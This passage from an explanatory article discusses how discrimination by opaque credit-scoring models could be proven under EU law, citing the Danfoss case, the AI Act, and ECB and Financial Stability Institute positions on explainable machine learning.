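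In Danfoss, a 1989 case about pay in Denmark, the court held that if a pay system is wholly opaque and a worker shows that women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that it does not discriminate. By analogy, a gap in an unexplained model's outcomes might be enough to shift the burden of proof, even if the claimant cannot explain the model. Claimants rarely have the data to show such a gap. The AI Act may help, because equality bodies can go through the market surveillance authority to request documents that the Act requires companies to keep.

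Once the burden has shifted to the company, it may argue that it needs postcode to predict defaults accurately. The curves of a readable model can be strong evidence on whether the practice is necessary, as can an equally accurate model that relies less on postcode. A low attribution score that the company calculated itself is weak evidence in its defence.

### What financial supervisors accept

Bank supervisors, by contrast, ask for explanations to make sure that banks understand their own models. In July 2025 the European Central Bank revised its guide to the models banks use to calculate how much capital they need. The revised guide allows machine learning models if they are adequately explainable and perform well enough to justify their complexity, but using a particular explanation method doesn't guarantee approval.

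A September 2025 paper from the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, warns that common explanation methods, including SHAP and LIME, can be inaccurate and unstable. The simulation by Bank of England staff described earlier supports this warning. The paper also suggests that supervisors could let banks use some models that are hard to explain, where better performance justifies it and other safeguards control the risk.

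These positions are about managing model risk and don't settle whether a model discriminates. A bank could explain exactly how its model uses postcode and satisfy its supervisor that it understands the risks. To find out whether the model discriminates, the bank would still have to compare approvals between groups and check how staff had recorded the defaults.
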